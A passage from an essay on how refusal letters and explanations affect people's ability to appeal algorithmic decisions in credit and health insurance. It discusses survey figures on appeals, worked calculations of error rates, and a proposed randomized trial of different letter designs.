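Robinson and Evans consider whether fair-sounding language could placate people who have suffered an injustice. They think their results make this unlikely, since people who object to an outcome mostly keep objecting however even-handed the judgment is. This is reassuring about people who already know they disagree. But an applicant who has never thought of the hospital stay as relevant has no objection yet, and a letter that seems fair could prevent one from forming. The persuasion research described earlier adds to the concern, because a best case followed by a rebuttal is particularly convincing.

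*Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) argues that researchers should study how explanations affect fairness together with people's right to contest the decision. One way to do this would be to count appeals separately for people who were wrongly refused and people who were rightly refused. A good letter would increase appeals in the first group without increasing them much in the second.

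### Who appeals and who wins

The best recent figures on appeals come from American health insurance. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* reports a survey from the second half of 2025 that included 4,589 privately insured adults under 65. Of these, 21% said that in the past year an insurer had refused to cover care that a doctor had recommended for them or a family member. The survey does not separate refusals that involved AI from the rest.

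Only about half of the people refused had appealed. Many of the others thought an appeal would make no difference, doubted they had the right to appeal, or didn't know whom to contact. A best case might persuade people who think an appeal is pointless, but only clear instructions for appealing will help those who don't know whom to contact. One man in the survey's focus groups, whose insurer had stopped paying for physical therapy after shoulder surgery, planned to ask his therapist to reword the request and "make a better case for me". The insurer could have used its letter to tell them both what that case should address.

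| Result of challenging the refusal | Refused before treatment | Refused after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer gave the person what they asked for, or part of it | 30% got the recommended care | 33% owed less or nothing |
| Insurer approved a different type of care | 25% | Does not apply |
| Insurer still refused | About a third | 36% |

Such figures are a poor measure of how often insurers are wrong. People who appeal are not a random sample of those refused, so we can't infer much from their success rate about everyone else. Some also win because they send documents that the insurer had never seen, so the refusal may have been reasonable when the insurer made it. Healthcare Dive, reporting on the survey, treats the number of successful appeals as a sign that insurers should have approved the care from the start, and some of these refusals surely were mistakes.

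The survey leaves wide uncertainty about how many refusals were wrong, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose half of the people who were refused before treatment appealed, 30% of those who appealed won the care they wanted, and the insurer decided every appeal correctly. Then out of 100 refusals, 15 were found on appeal to be mistakes. The 50 people who never appealed might all have had hopeless cases or all had good ones, so the share of refusals that were wrong could be anything from 15% to 65%.

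The disability claims that Pasquale and Malgieri cite allow a better estimate of the error rate, because the figures cover everyone who applied, not only those who appealed. Of every 100 applicants, 36 succeeded at first and 59 in the end, so at least 23 of the 64 who were initially refused, or 36%, later succeeded. This is not quite an error rate, because some applicants may have become more ill or found better evidence, and some who gave up may have had good claims.

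Official statistics on health insurance can't supply the missing data. According to the Commonwealth Fund, federal law requires most health plans, including employers' plans, to report their refusals and appeals, but the government has enforced this only for plans sold through the 30 insurance marketplaces it runs.

The success rate of appeals is a poor way to judge refusal letters, too. Imagine an insurer that refuses 1,000 requests, 100 of them wrongly, and whose reviewers always reach the right answer. It tries two kinds of letter:

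| | Principal reasons only | Best case added |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals from the 100 people wrongly refused | 50 | 80 |
| Appeals from the 900 people rightly refused | 50 | 150 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 50% | 35% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 50 | 20 |

When the letter includes the best case, a smaller share of appeals succeeds, although the insurer corrects 30 more mistakes. The new letter encourages weak appeals, which can be hard on the people who make them. Among people who challenged a refusal to pay for treatment they had already received, and had an answer by the time of the survey, more than 60% waited a month or longer for that answer. Some in the focus groups said that their doctor's office had threatened to send the unpaid bill to debt collectors while they waited. Whether correcting 30 more mistakes justifies 100 more failed appeals depends on what is at stake, and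 for cancer treatment it surely does.

A letter is also only part of what people say they need to contest a decision. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that people affected by algorithmic decisions want help from others in making sense of the decision, support while they contest it, and clarity about who is responsible. Stating the best case gives the person an argument, but they still have to pursue the appeal themselves.

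### Getting a better result later

Counterfactual explanations are the natural choice for people who want to succeed next time. But the change that is easiest for software to recommend may not be the one the applicant would choose. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes a two-day study in which 41 people faced realistic credit applications and chose between possible changes. It proposes that people judge a change by how acceptable and how large it is, and that some features matter more to them than others. Our applicant might prefer to wait another year in the same job, even if a raise of 2,500 is the smallest change by the lender's measure. Participants in Binns and colleagues' study were also unimpressed by advice they considered unrealistic, and thought that the people who received it did not deserve the result.

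People can also misapply advice that they seem to understand. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000, has $4,000 in her account and learns that her balance is too low for a loan. The bank shows her a similar file that it would have approved. To act on this, she has to guess the general rule behind it. She might assume that any higher balance will do, or that she can save more slowly if her salary goes up. The paper shows that these natural guesses can be wrong for the model that made the decision. It proposes that each explanation come with a card listing the conclusions people can safely draw.

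These studies measure what people choose and infer, not whether they later get the loan. Even a lender that followed its applicants for a year would have to interpret the results carefully, because the applicants who manage to follow the advice may be those whose finances were already improving and who would have succeeded without it.

### Trying it on people who have really been refused

No known study has taken people whom an AI actually refused and given them the best case in their favour. The experiments on arguing the other side, described earlier, measured whether decision-makers became more accurate. The experiments on fairness used fictional applicants, and the judgments that credited the loser were about strangers. It is reasonable to expect that a best case would lead more people to appeal when they have good grounds, but this is a guess.

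A lender could test whether the best case helps refused applicants by sending them different letters at random. One group would get only the principal reasons, another would also get a counterfactual, and another would also get the best case. Independent reviewers who didn't know which letter each person had received would read every file and judge whether the refusal was right. The lender could then compare how many people in each group appealed, separately for right and wrong refusals. It could also test whether applicants had understood the decision by asking them to predict the result for a slightly different application.

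The trial would have to be large, because wrong refusals may be a small share of the total. If 10% are wrong, sending each letter to 2,000 people would reach about 200 with good grounds to appeal, enough to detect a rise in their appeals from 50% to 65%. If each letter went to 200 people, only about 20 would have good grounds, and chance could easily hide the same rise.

A trial would also raise an ethical problem, because the researchers need to see who appeals before anyone corrects the mistakes. That delay would be indefensible for urgent medical treatment. The trial could start with store cards or small loans, where waiting a few weeks does limited harm. Reviewers would read the files as soon as the deadline for appeals had passed, and the lender would then approve everyone it had wrongly refused, including those who never appealed.
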